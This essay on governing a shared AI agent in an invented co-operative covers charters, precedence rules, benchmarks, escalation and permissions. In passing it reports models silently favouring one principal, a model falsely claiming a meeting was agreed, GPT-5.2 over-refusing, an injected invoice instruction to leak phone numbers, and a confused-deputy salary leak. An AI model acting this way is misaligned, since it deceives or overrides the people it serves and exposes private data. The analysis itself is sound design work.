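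Suppose the co-operative's agent learns how to split each €100 of upkeep between the garden and the stairwell by averaging the splits that three members show it. Two of them show €20 for the garden, and the third wants €40. If he honestly shows €40, the garden gets about €27. If he shows €80, it gets the €40 he wanted. In a group of *N*, a member can get the amount they want by showing *N* times that amount, minus the sum of what the others show, which here is 3 × 40 − 40 = 80. Fickinger and colleagues derive this rule for a widely used family of learning methods and show that a computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration.

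Whether someone gains by exaggerating their preferences depends on what the other people want. An earlier version of the work, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), simulated pairs of people teaching a robot to move around a small grid. A person did best by being honest when the pair's tastes overlapped, and by misleading the robot when they didn't.

Fickinger and colleagues study a remedy in which people experience the results of what they demonstrate. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their rewards through their own actions. Let *β* be the weight a person gives to the direct results of their own demonstration, relative to the results of the machine's later actions. If the person makes a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to *M*, choosing something other than their favourite loses them at least *β*, and influencing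 the machine gains them at most *M*. Honesty is therefore best whenever *β* is greater than *M*.

Weaker consequences also help. With three voters, three options and a simple "most votes wins" rule, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to vote strategically falls from 1/3 when *β* is 0 to 1/9 when it is 1. These figures imply a reduction of 2/9, but the earlier version gives 1/9, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. They think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences.

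The co-operative's agent could apply this idea by learning how much members value the garden from the hours they work in it instead of from a survey. But then a member with two jobs would seem not to care about the garden. Asking members to pay would have a similar flaw. Fickinger and colleagues point out that when some people are richer than others, it is hard to infer how much they value something from what they will pay.

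An agent that sees only people's first choices can also miss a good compromise. Suppose one member values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Neither member would choose the middle option, although its combined value is 0.8 and that of each other option is 0.6. Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that rewards each person only for options they haven't chosen before, so that they also reveal their second and third choices. It guarantees only a fraction of the best possible total value, and the guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. They describe the problems they studied as fairly simple and the wider problem as open.

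When an organisation lets an agent learn from people's corrections, a member who complains about every answer may teach it more than 50 who are satisfied. It's safer to use what the agent learns as material for the charter's drafter, who can ask the quieter members whether it's true.

### Schneider's case for constitutional agents

Members with a charter may still depend on an administrator to carry it out. Nathan Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* uses the term "implicit feudalism" for the way people tolerate centralised and largely unaccountable rule in online communities, from big platforms to small group chats. Running a server takes expertise, so people who have it, and those who employ them, have gained power over everyone else. They have also designed online spaces with strict hierarchies of permissions. Even at Social.coop, a democratic social media server that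 Schneider belongs to, the technical team sometimes implements the community's decisions slowly or not at all.

Schneider used to favour "modular politics", in which fixed software controls the administrator's powers and members add the procedures they want. A group chat, for instance, could install a referendum module to vote out its administrator. The software always gives the same result for the same votes, so members don't have to rely on anyone's goodwill. But he concedes the idea hasn't caught on. Decidim, a platform of this kind for cities, needs governments willing to give up power, and organisations on Aragon, a platform that uses blockchains, have suffered from hacking and people gaming the rules. Complicated modules may also put the technical experts back in charge.

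He reluctantly changed his mind after two developments. Anthropic wrote the guidance for its Claude models as a readable essay of nearly 30,000 words instead of a long list of commands. Users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that operates people's computers, showed that software could manage technical systems from ordinary-language requests, although he mentions the mayhem that followed. He therefore proposes that each community write a constitution in plain language and give it to an agent with administrator powers. Members could then change how they govern themselves without a programmer. They could still set fixed checks, such as allowing a large majority to overrule the agent.

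*Govbot* (Schneider, 2026) describes a prototype bot that runs a community's decisions under its written constitution. When a member sends it a proposal, the language model looks up the relevant parts of the constitution, checks its records of earlier decisions, sets a deadline and counts the votes. It uses ordinary code for arithmetic, dates and random draws. It carries out the result through its administrator account and logs its reasons, citing the clauses it relied on. No voting system is built into the code, so a community can switch from majority rule to a jury by rewriting the constitution. In February 2026 the bot worked on Mastodon, a social network whose servers different groups run, and support for Discord and Telegram was planned. Schneider called it early-stage software and reported no trial with a real community.

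### How far an agent can interpret a charter

*Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026), the example text that comes with the bot, shows how hard it is to write clearly for an agent. One clause lets a two-thirds vote halt the bot at once, but it doesn't specify two thirds of whom. In the invented co-operative, that could mean 40 of the 60 members, or two of the three awake at the time. Another line reads "Supermajority (2/3) can immediately halt pending appeals", which could mean stopping the bot until an appeal is over or stopping the appeals. Under the text, the bot must ask the community about any serious ambiguity, but it has to detect the ambiguity first, and a model that has settled on one reading may not detect another.

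Schneider also accepts that an agent may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the co-operative's agent reads a clause the usual way 95% of the time and gets 300 repair requests a year, about 15 members will get a different decision from neighbours with the same problem. Human managers are inconsistent too, and Schneider notes that every system of government combines fixed rules with judgement. The co-operative can let the agent use judgement where that is useful and have ordinary software enforce numerical limits, such as the €1,000 limit.

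Schneider also concedes that the main models have biases from their training data and design. He suggests that a well-written constitution could compensate for them, but he offers no evidence. Members can hardly write a clause against a bias they haven't noticed. They could look for one by sending the agent the same report of a leak twice, once in polished prose and once in broken English, and comparing how urgent it rates each version. They would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

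The hardest question is who makes the final decision about what the charter means. In Schneider's example, the bot's interpretations are non-binding, and one clause lets members override them by constitutional amendment, which needs at least three times as many votes for as against. Another clause lets members overturn an interpretation on appeal by an ordinary majority. If members of the co-operative voted 35 to 20 against the agent's reading, they would win under the second clause and lose under the first. The agent would have to count the votes and decide which clause applied, even though the appeal was against its own reading.

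In an emergency, Schneider's text leaves "ultimate technical control" with the server's administrator. That is sensible, because someone has to be able to shut down a faulty bot, but it means the administrator is still a kind of feudal lord. The agent could reduce how often members need the administrator's help. It is less clear whether it would save them work overall, since Schneider cites research by his colleagues suggesting that people may end up spending their effort on managing the bots.

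### Sample clauses for the co-operative

A charter needs to cover at least the agent's purpose and limits, the meaning of the charter's key terms, what the agent does when the text is unclear, whose instruction prevails when two conflict, and how members can appeal, change the text and stop the agent. The sums, periods and majorities in the invented co-operative's clauses are illustrative.

| Part | Sample clause |
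|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent answers members' questions about the building and orders repairs for which the co-operative is responsible. It takes on other work only if the members add it to this charter. |
| Key terms | A repair is urgent if waiting seven days would probably injure someone, cause further damage, or leave a home without water, heating or power. It is affordable if the money left in this quarter's repairs budget covers it. |
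| Routine repairs | The agent orders a repair of up to €1,000 if it is affordable, and deals with urgent repairs first. |
| Large repairs | Board members vote on whether to order the repair and give their reasons. The agent counts only the votes on the order. |
| Unclear text | If two readings of a clause would lead to different actions, the agent does neither and asks the manager. She records her answer where all members can read it. |
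| Appeal | Any member may appeal against a decision or a reading of this charter. Three members from outside the board, drawn by lot, decide within seven days. The agent doesn't draw the names or count the votes. Their reading applies until the members change the clause. |
| Amendment | Any member or the board may propose a change. After 14 days of discussion, it passes if at least 30 members vote and two thirds of them agree. The manager installs the new text, and a board member checks it. |
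| Stopping | The manager or any board member may suspend the agent. It restarts when three board members agree. |

The amendment clause sets a minimum turnout so that one member cannot rewrite the constitution alone. Schneider's example has no minimum because he wants to avoid tiring voters, and it relies on high majorities instead. But under a three-to-one rule, a single vote in favour would pass an amendment if nobody else voted.

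A plumber may arrive before the three members have met to hear an appeal. The agent should therefore put an order on hold when someone appeals, as long as it can still cancel the order and nobody is in danger. After an irreversible repair, a successful appeal can only change what the agent does next time.

Before members vote on a clause, the manager could have the agent apply it to 20 old repair requests, five times each, without letting it order anything. If the agent gives different answers to the same request, the clause is probably too vague. If it gives the same answer every time and that answer surprises the members, they have misunderstood the clause. Anyone who proposes an amendment should run the same test on the whole amended charter, because a new clause can be clear and still contradict an existing one.

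## Handling conflicting instructions

The invented co-operative's charter has clauses on repairs, appeals and amendments, but it still needs a precedence rule to settle whose instruction prevails when two conflict. Without one, the agent may well pick a side and not mention it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized language models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of replies when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible. On ordinary tasks, only 22% of answers stated that the roles were incompatible, while 36% hinted at a tension and 42% gave no sign of one.

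In 45% of the answers, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but the AI model that Lee and colleagues used as a judge rated 35% of these as closer to one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer. Two board members who got such an answer would have no reason to suspect that it favoured one of them. The experiment used roles in a single prompt, not messages from real colleagues, and larger models may be more open about conflicts. Still, a group shouldn't assume that its agent will ask when instructions clash.

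### Four kinds of conflict

Some orders are incompatible. The chairwoman tells the co-operative's agent to have the hedge cut on Friday, and another board member tells it to wait until the blackbirds have left their nest. Other orders would each be fine alone but together exceed the budget. One member asks for an €800 window repair and another for a €700 intercom repair, but only €1,200 is left this quarter. An order can also conflict with the charter, for example when a board member tells the agent to replace the broken gate for €1,500 without waiting for the three votes the charter requires. A new order can also conflict with an old one. In January the manager told the agent to keep contractors out of the roof space until someone had checked it for asbestos, and in June a member asks the agent to send somebody up to fix the aerial.

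The table compares six ways of settling these conflicts. Subject-matter authority means the person responsible for the topic decides, and escalation means stopping to refer the decision to a named person or body.

| Rule | Hedge: incompatible orders | Window and intercom: one budget | Gate: order against the charter | Roof: old order against new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Fast, but the chairwoman may not know about the nest | Senior people get their repairs first | No help, because the charter binds the board too | A senior person's outdated order survives |
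| Subject-matter authority | Works if somebody is responsible for the garden | The treasurer knows how much is left, but not whose repair matters more | Works only if the charter lets somebody grant exceptions | Works well if the manager knows whether the check has happened |
| Latest instruction | Whoever writes last wins, so both keep writing | The member who asked first loses out | Anyone can repeal the charter with a message | Right if the manager has changed her mind, dangerous if a member didn't know about the asbestos |
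| Weighted compromise | Half a hedge satisfies nobody | Can work, for example by repairing the window and patching the intercom for €300 | Turns a limit into a suggestion | Half a safety ban makes no sense |
| Escalation | Good, because the hedge can wait | Good if the repairs are equally urgent | Necessary if the board member reports an emergency | Good if the agent can reach the manager |
| Refusal | The hedge stays uncut, so one side wins anyway | Both members go without, although there is money for one | The right default | Safe, but the aerial may stay broken long after the check |

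When instructions conflict, the charter has to come first, because the members' vote on it would mean little if a senior person could override it with a message. Within the charter, it is usually better to follow the person responsible for the subject than the most senior person, because the person responsible tends to know more about it. The co-operative's table of decision rights already names many of these people. Rank can still settle small, urgent matters that nobody is responsible for, but often it can't, because the five board members are equal in rank.

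The co-operative also cannot rely on the order of authority that developers build into their models. Developers commonly train models to follow system instructions over a user's, but the treasurer's and the manager's messages both reach the model under the user role, so they have the same rank. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, point out that such hierarchies typically have fewer than five levels and depend on fixed roles such as "system" and "user". They built a test with up to 12 levels, in which every instruction comes with its own level of privilege. An organisation using such a system would still have to decide who gets which level.

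Following the latest instruction makes sense when the same person has changed their mind, but a model may not do so consistently. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 publicly downloadable models. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. So whether an agent favours the older or the newer instruction may depend on whether the chat software combines members' messages.

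Laddha and colleagues also placed a policy at the start of the system message, where an organisation might put its charter. When later lines conflicted with the policy, all of Alibaba's Qwen models followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted at all. The co-operative should therefore test its own agent with orders that break the charter.

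A precedence clause for the co-operative could read: "This charter prevails over any instruction. Within it, the instruction of the person responsible for the matter prevails. If that person has given two conflicting instructions, the later one applies. In all other cases, the agent escalates." Under this clause, the manager's ban on entering the roof would still apply after the member's request in June. The agent should also store the ban's condition, so that it asks the manager about the asbestos check instead of refusing to fix the aerial for years.

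### Weighing people's preferences

The two members who want a window and an intercom don't disagree with each other, and neither may know that the other has asked. The agent could deal with requests in the order they arrive, but that rewards people who ask early in the quarter. It could instead compare how much each repair matters to everyone, using the weighted sum of Yang and colleagues:

maximise Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*) over all actions *a* in *F*,

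where *Uᵢ* and *wᵢ* are again each person's utility and weight, and *F* is the set of permitted actions. Two hard limits define *F*. Under the precedence limit, the agent may not grant a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority. Under the access limit, it may not reveal private information to anyone whom the organisation's policy doesn't authorise to see it.

Suppose the invented co-operative also rents out a few flats, whose tenants have a representative. The front door sticks, and the agent has to choose between replacing it (option A) and repairing it (option B).

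| | Weight | A: new door | B: repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Manager | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Tenants' representative | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The new door has the higher weighted sum. If the treasurer has strict precedence, the agent must repair the old door instead, because the precedence limit excludes the new one before any weighing starts. Under the weighted sum, the treasurer can also get the repair chosen by exaggerating his score for it from 6 to 7, which raises its total to 4.7, above the new door's.

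The result also depends on small differences in the weights that few groups could justify. If the manager's and the representative's weights stay in the same proportion to each other, the repair wins once the treasurer's weight rises from 0.5 to above about 0.53.

The co-operative could make exaggeration pointless by giving each person's favourite option 10 and their least favourite 0. But then both doors would score 5, because the treasurer's weight equals the other two combined. With only two options, this scale also ignores how strongly people feel, so the sum becomes a weighted vote.

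*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a milder form of precedence that separates each person's core goals from their preferences. The agent must meet the core goals of the people with the highest authority, and everything else goes into the weighted sum. If the treasurer's core goal is to spend no more than €2,000 on the door, a new door costing €1,800 meets it. His dislike of the new door counts only as a preference, so the agent can still choose it. But this gives him a reason to call every preference a core goal, so the charter should specify which limits he may set.

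The weighted sum is most useful for ranking many small requests, where a slightly wrong weight does little harm. It's a poor way to settle a serious dispute, because people who lose will ask who chose the weights.

### How well models follow a precedence rule

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated workplace tasks. The tests of conflicting instructions use a strict order of precedence, while the meeting test gives everyone equal weight. Another test covers access to confidential information.

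The instruction-selection test has 304 scenarios. In each, a model receives an overall objective and requests from several people. Each person has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. The model must list which requests it accepts and which it refuses. In one example, the chief executive wants to halt the development of a new model, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. The score, F₁, is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the model accepted and the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept four requests but accepts three, two of them correctly, it scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 4), or 57%.

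The execution test has 187 scenarios with compatible requests and 368 with conflicting ones. The model writes the replies, and a program checks whether they meet requirements such as a limit of 100 words. In the meeting test, the agent must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend. In half of the 216 scenarios, the simulated participants state their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it.

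| Model | Selecting instructions (F₁, %) | Carrying them out (%) | Arranging a meeting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores for selecting and carrying out instructions, and GLM-5.3 was best at arranging meetings. GPT-5.2 did badly at selection because it was too strict, accepting only 46% of the requests it should have accepted. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish three ways such failures can arise: a model can overlook a relevant instruction, misjudge which instructions apply, or judge correctly but write a reply that doesn't follow from that judgement. A clearer precedence rule might help with the second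 failure but not the third.

Nearly all the models did worse when requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Execution scores fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

Disagreement may do less harm than these figures suggest, because the two groups of scenarios contain different tasks. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues report tests in which four older models received one person's request at a time. For the conflict scenarios, they used only requests from the people with the most authority. Even without disagreement, GPT-5.2 scored 86.4% on requests from the compatible scenarios and 77.7% on those from the conflict scenarios, a gap of 8.7 points. The gap was 11.1 points when it received everyone's requests together. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap was larger with one person (20.8 points) than with several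 (17.3).

Harder tasks may therefore explain most of the fall for these two models, but conflict did seem to hurt the weaker models. When they saw one person's request at a time, GPT-4o mini's gap shrank from 17.6 points to 5.5 and Qwen3-30B's disappeared. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't among the four models, so these results don't show how much of its 7.4-point fall comes from disagreement.

Yang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the conflict scenarios. The first gave the models a verified register of everyone's identity, role and authority, and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8, and the changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini were small enough to be chance. The second was a gate outside the model that let through only the requests of the people with the most authority. It raised GPT-4o mini's score by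 15.3 points. Qwen3-30B's fell by 5.2, which may be chance, though Yang and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove context a model needs. The gate also required knowing in advance whose requests should take priority, which a real organisation often has to work out.

Job titles can interfere with a precedence rule too. In another version of the test, the most junior person had the most authority, and the prompt explained that authority came from responsibility for the task, not from job title. Three models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points. If the co-operative makes a new volunteer responsible for the garden, it should check that the agent doesn't still put the chairwoman's instructions first.

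Scheduling meetings was the hardest test. Even GLM-5.3 succeeded only 85.2% of the time when participants gave their availability at the start, and 75.0% when they held some of it back. When Yang and colleagues kept the same constraints but replaced the participants with one organiser who had all their calendars, the four models they tried succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of several people. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed to meet on Wednesday at 10:30, although a required participant had just said that he had to maintain a critical system then.

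All of these people were simulated, and replacing the model that played the participants lowered success at arranging meetings by 3 to 28 points. Human raters found a sample of the meeting and access scenarios plausible, but the sample included none of the tests of conflicting instructions.

More importantly, the tests give the model a hierarchy, whereas a real group has to agree on its own. Yang and colleagues call the hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and warn that ranking people by seniority alone can reinforce existing power inequalities. They think authority should come from explicit policies that people can check, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions. A score of 97% is therefore evidence that a model can apply a ranking, but not that the ranking is fair.

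### Resolving conflicts by doing things in order

Some conflicts disappear if the agent does things in the right order. If a member wants a broken window replaced and the treasurer wants to see a quote first, the agent can get the quote, show it to the treasurer and then place the order. Org-Agent, the system of Zhuang and colleagues, plans work this way. In each step, the agent gathers information, makes a decision or replies to somebody. The model identifies which steps need the results of others and removes any circular dependencies so that the software can sort the steps into a workable order. Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, and the system revises the plan when somebody's reply changes what remains to be done.

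Zhuang and colleagues give an example from the Muses-Bench meeting test in which two participants, Eve and David, had to attend. Without Org-Agent, the model chose Wednesday because most people liked it, although Eve had repeatedly said she couldn't come. With Org-Agent, the model found that Friday at 14:00 was a backup time for David. It asked him to confirm that time, proposed it to the others, and scheduled the meeting for Friday.

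Zhuang and colleagues compared three models with and without the system:

| Model | Average over all tests | Carrying out instructions | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 → 72.4 | 58.7 → 73.4 | 37.0 → 60.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.8 → 85.0 | 81.2 → 83.8 | 75.9 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5 → 68.8 | 63.5 → 81.8 | 36.1 → 51.9 |

The strongest of the three models gained least from Org-Agent. Each extra participant lowered GPT-4o mini's score in the meeting test by 1.7 points with Org-Agent and 4.6 points without it, so the system may be more useful in larger groups. But it also made some results worse, including Qwen3-32B's protection of confidential information. These meeting scores aren't directly comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, because Zhuang and colleagues used only the scenarios in which participants hold back information and had each model play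 the participants as well.

The ordering of steps contributed less than the tools for finding records and remembering earlier results. GPT-4o mini's average fell by 1.3 points when Zhuang and colleagues removed the links between steps, and by 5.3 when they kept the links but disabled most of those tools. The co-operative may therefore gain more from a reliable list of who has asked for what than from a sophisticated planner.

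Fan and colleagues' system, Harness-MU, leaves less of the decision to the model. Ordinary code first looks up each person's authority and permissions, and another component uses them to prepare a separate plan for each person. The model then answers each person separately, without seeing the others' conversation histories, so one member can't slip an instruction into another's answer. A final check blocks replies that reveal information to the wrong person and sends back replies that miss a required goal. Fan and colleagues tested the system with four models on Muses-Bench, where the hierarchy is known, and report that the largest gain in instruction-following accuracy was 48.9 percentage points. In the co-operative, code could reliably enforce a rule that the treasurer decides on spending, but it couldn't determine whether the hedge dispute is about spending or about birds.

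### Several principals with separate incentives

Economists studied agents with several principals long before people shared AI agents. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses what happens when several principals independently try to influence one agent. Sometimes the principals choose to share the agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In other cases they don't choose to, but the agent's position affects them all. For example, a brand manager may answer to both the marketing and the financial vice-president, each of whom has some control over her pay.

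In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals can't see what the agent does, so each promises payments that depend on the results. The agent cares only about the total payment, so each principal can cancel out the others' promises and add her own. The arrangement is stable only when no principal wants to change the total. Bernheim and Whinston prove that, in a stable arrangement, the principals together pay no more than necessary for whatever the agent does.

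However, the agent may be doing the wrong thing. Principals acting separately can reach the best joint result if co-operating would get them the same result as being able to watch the agent, at no extra cost. Otherwise, acting separately generally makes things worse, partly because each of *J* principals counts only 1/*J* of the benefit of encouraging more effort, but the full extra cost. Under certain conditions, the agent then works less hard than the principals would jointly want.

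Many of these assumptions don't hold for an AI agent, which receives no pay, doesn't worry about an uncertain income and can't turn down the job for a better offer. The co-operative can also record what the agent does, but if nobody reads the record, the board knows as little as the principals in the model.

Separate principals do as well as co-operating ones when the agent has no preference between its possible actions. This result may not apply to AI agents, even if they have no such preference, because it depends on payments, which let principals who care more offer more. Instructions are free, so a board member who slightly prefers a tidy hedge can give an order as firmly as one who would be very upset about the blackbirds. The buyer-friendly compromises that Lee and colleagues found also suggest that a model may favour some people's interests even though it has no stake in the outcome.

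In the model, any principal can make the agent stop working by offering it bad enough terms. This assumption fits the co-operative surprisingly well, because any board member can suspend the agent.

Bernheim and Whinston treat principals who decide together as a single principal, even if they disagree. Their example is a company's shareholders, who have a procedure for deciding collectively how to pay the managers. The co-operative's charter can give its board a similar procedure, provided that members don't reopen every decision in private. Bernheim and Whinston also propose an intermediary who receives every principal's offers and is the only one to deal with the agent. They stress that this works only if the principals can't go around the intermediary. So once someone has settled a dispute about the hedge, the agent should refer any further orders about it to that person.

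### Escalating a conflict

Escalation takes up people's time, so the agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let *p* be the chance that it would choose wrongly, *L* the loss from a wrong choice, and *D* the cost of the delay and interruption. The agent should ask when *pL* is greater than *D*. If two members want different light bulbs, and the wrong one costs €4 to replace, the agent should pick one and tell them both. If there's a 30% chance it has misunderstood a €900 paint order, the expected loss is €270, which is more than a day's delay is likely to cost. The agent's estimate of *p* may be poor, so the charter should list cases in which it must always ask, such as work that nobody can undo.

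The invented co-operative could use this procedure:

1. Before acting on an order, the agent compares it with the charter, standing instructions and unfinished orders. Ordinary software compares sums and dates. For the rest, the software asks the model directly whether the new order conflicts with anything.
2. If there is a conflict that the precedence clause doesn't settle, the agent puts the disputed action on hold. It doesn't cancel anything that people have already agreed.
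3. It sends one message to everyone involved. The message quotes both orders in full, explains what waiting would cost and gives a deadline for the decision.
4. A board member who gave neither order decides. The board keeps a rota so that there is always a decider and a deputy.
5. If the decider doesn't answer by the deadline, the agent asks the deputy. If the deputy doesn't answer either, it follows the default that the charter sets for that kind of decision.
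6. The agent tells both people the result and the reason, and records them next to the original orders.

The direct question in the first step is based on Lee and colleagues' finding that models acknowledge conflicts much more often when asked about them. They didn't test asking as a safeguard, and their models still failed to acknowledge a conflict in 28% of direct checks, so members should also be able to report conflicts themselves.

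While it waits, the agent should carry on with unrelated work. It may collect quotes and photographs, reserve an appointment that it can cancel for free, and tell affected people about the delay. It may not spend the disputed money or tell one person that the other has agreed. It also may not ask one board member after another until somebody gives the answer it needs to proceed.

If somebody is in danger or damage is spreading, the agent should do only what is needed to make things safe, within its usual spending limit. For example, if two board members disagree about how to repair a leaking bathroom, it can send a plumber to shut off the water but not to replace the tiles.

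Waiting can also decide the dispute. If the agent leaves the hedge alone, the member who wants to protect the blackbirds gets her way. But if a gardener is already due on Friday and the agent does nothing, he will cut the hedge. The agent should therefore set the deadline for Thursday morning, while it can still postpone the visit, and the charter's default should be to postpone work that can't be undone. The agent shouldn't treat silence as consent, because then people could win by sending orders while their opponents are on holiday. If the same kind of dispute keeps recurring, the board should propose a clause that settles it.

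## Setting permissions and confidentiality

When two orders conflict, the invented co-operative's agent sends both in full to everyone involved. Suppose a member who now uses a wheelchair has asked the agent to have her bathroom door widened. The agent needs to know about the wheelchair to order the right door, but the neighbour whose order conflicted with hers also learns about her health from a message about scheduling.

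A group therefore has to decide who may learn what its agent has read, as well as what the agent may read. In the co-operative, the board grants the agent access to members' records for a stated purpose and period, but the agent could use that access in different ways. It could use its own account and reach the same records whoever asks. It could use the permissions of the person asking. Or it could use only what everyone in its audience may see, where the audience is everyone who can see its output.

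### The confused deputy

An agent with its own account may have access to records that some of its users don't. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this caused a problem with a much simpler program at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The program was a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. It kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so Hardy's colleagues gave it permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one of them chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

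The confused deputy problem arises when someone induces a program to use its wide access for a person who lacks that access. Hardy called a compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for AI agents as a case where the set of permitted pairs includes (agent, record) but not (user, record). In its example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, hands over the list.

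Hardy's team first added a command that let the compiler choose whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer "capabilities", tokens that identify a file and give the holder the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler.

AI agents make the problem harder. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), their decisions depend on the prompt and partly on chance, and the harmful request can arrive inside an email or a document. For instance, a contractor's invoice could contain an instruction for the co-operative's agent to forward the members' phone numbers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

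### One question about arrears

Suppose the invented co-operative's agent, its treasurer and an ordinary member may read these kinds of record:

- Agent: *A* = {rents, arrears, medical adaptations, contracts}
- Treasurer: *T* = {rents, arrears, contracts}
- Member: *M* = {contracts}

The treasurer asks, in a channel the member can read, which flats are behind with the rent. The symbol ∩ means "what these sets have in common".

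| Whose permissions | Records the agent may use | What the member can learn | Useful work this blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, with full access | *A*: all four kinds | Who is in arrears and, if he asks, who has medical adaptations | None |
| The agent's own, cut down to what the member may see | Contracts | Contracts | Anything in this channel that needs the other records |
| The asker's | *A* ∩ *T*: rents, arrears, contracts | Who is in arrears | Scheduled jobs, which have no asker; ordering a grab rail for someone whose medical record the asker may not read |
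| The audience's | *A* ∩ *T* ∩ *M*: contracts | Contracts | The treasurer's question, unless he asks it privately |

Using the asker's permissions prevents the confused deputy problem. If the member asks about arrears, the agent may use only *A* ∩ *M*, which contains only contracts, so it refuses. But if the treasurer asks, the agent correctly answers him because he is entitled to the arrears, and the member reads the answer too.

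Limiting the agent to records that everyone in the chat may see protects the arrears, but it can make the agent nearly useless in a large group, such as a chat with all 60 members. Each added reader can reduce what the agent may use but never expand it. If the manager adds a plumber to the chat for a day, the agent may have to stop discussing contracts too. The simplest remedy is for the agent to reply to the treasurer privately, so that only his permissions apply and it can answer his question.

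The agent should also refuse in the same words whether or not a record exists. If it tells a member "I can't discuss the adaptations in flat 12" but "there are none in flat 14", the member can work out that flat 12 has adaptations.

These sets are too coarse for real use, because a member who may read only contracts can't ask about her own rent. The co-operative would have to give each member access to contracts and to the records about her.

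Some jobs also need information that nobody in the conversation is allowed to see. To order a grab rail, the agent has to read a medical record, but the contractor needs only the address, the rail's length and its mounting height. *MNC* (2026) proposes a protocol for sharing only the minimum necessary. In its example, an agent knows why someone is unavailable, but the person or program arranging a meeting needs only a free time. The co-operative could let its agent use medical records for a short list of such jobs and specify what the agent may pass on for each.

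### What vendors chose

Claude Tag uses its own accounts, and administrators set its access for each channel. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) argues that agents now keep working long after the person who made the request has logged off, and that when several people direct one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. Anthropic accepts that a member who can't open a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's settings allow. Anthropic also warns administrators in its setup guide that whatever the agent's account can reach in a channel is available to every member of that channel.

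PromptQL's *The world's first multiplayer AI coworker you can @-tag in Microsoft Teams* calls a fixed identity for each channel a confused-deputy risk, and claims that the company's own bot instead takes on the permissions of whoever it is answering. The objection is fair if an administrator gives the agent wide access so that it can fix bugs, without realising that this opens the repository to the whole channel. It doesn't apply if she limits the agent's account to what every member may see, which Anthropic says administrators can do. But she would have to remember to narrow its access again when somebody with less access joins. The post doesn't explain how PromptQL's bot treats people in a thread who are allowed to see less than the asker, so the treasurer's question could still expose the arrears.

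Anthropic has since mixed the two designs. In June 2026 it wrote that, because channels used no personal credentials, a shared channel could "never become a side door into someone's private documents". Anthropic's *personal connectors* now describes how Claude can use a member's own connected tools, such as a calendar, when that member makes a request in a channel. Claude asks for permission first and doesn't use one member's tools for another's request. But everyone in the channel can see what it posts, and an organisation can't turn the feature off with a single setting.

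Anthropic also plans a check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the asker's permissions allow it. In the co-operative's example, with full access in the channel, the check gives *A* ∩ *T*, so the member would still learn who is in arrears.

### Checking the answer

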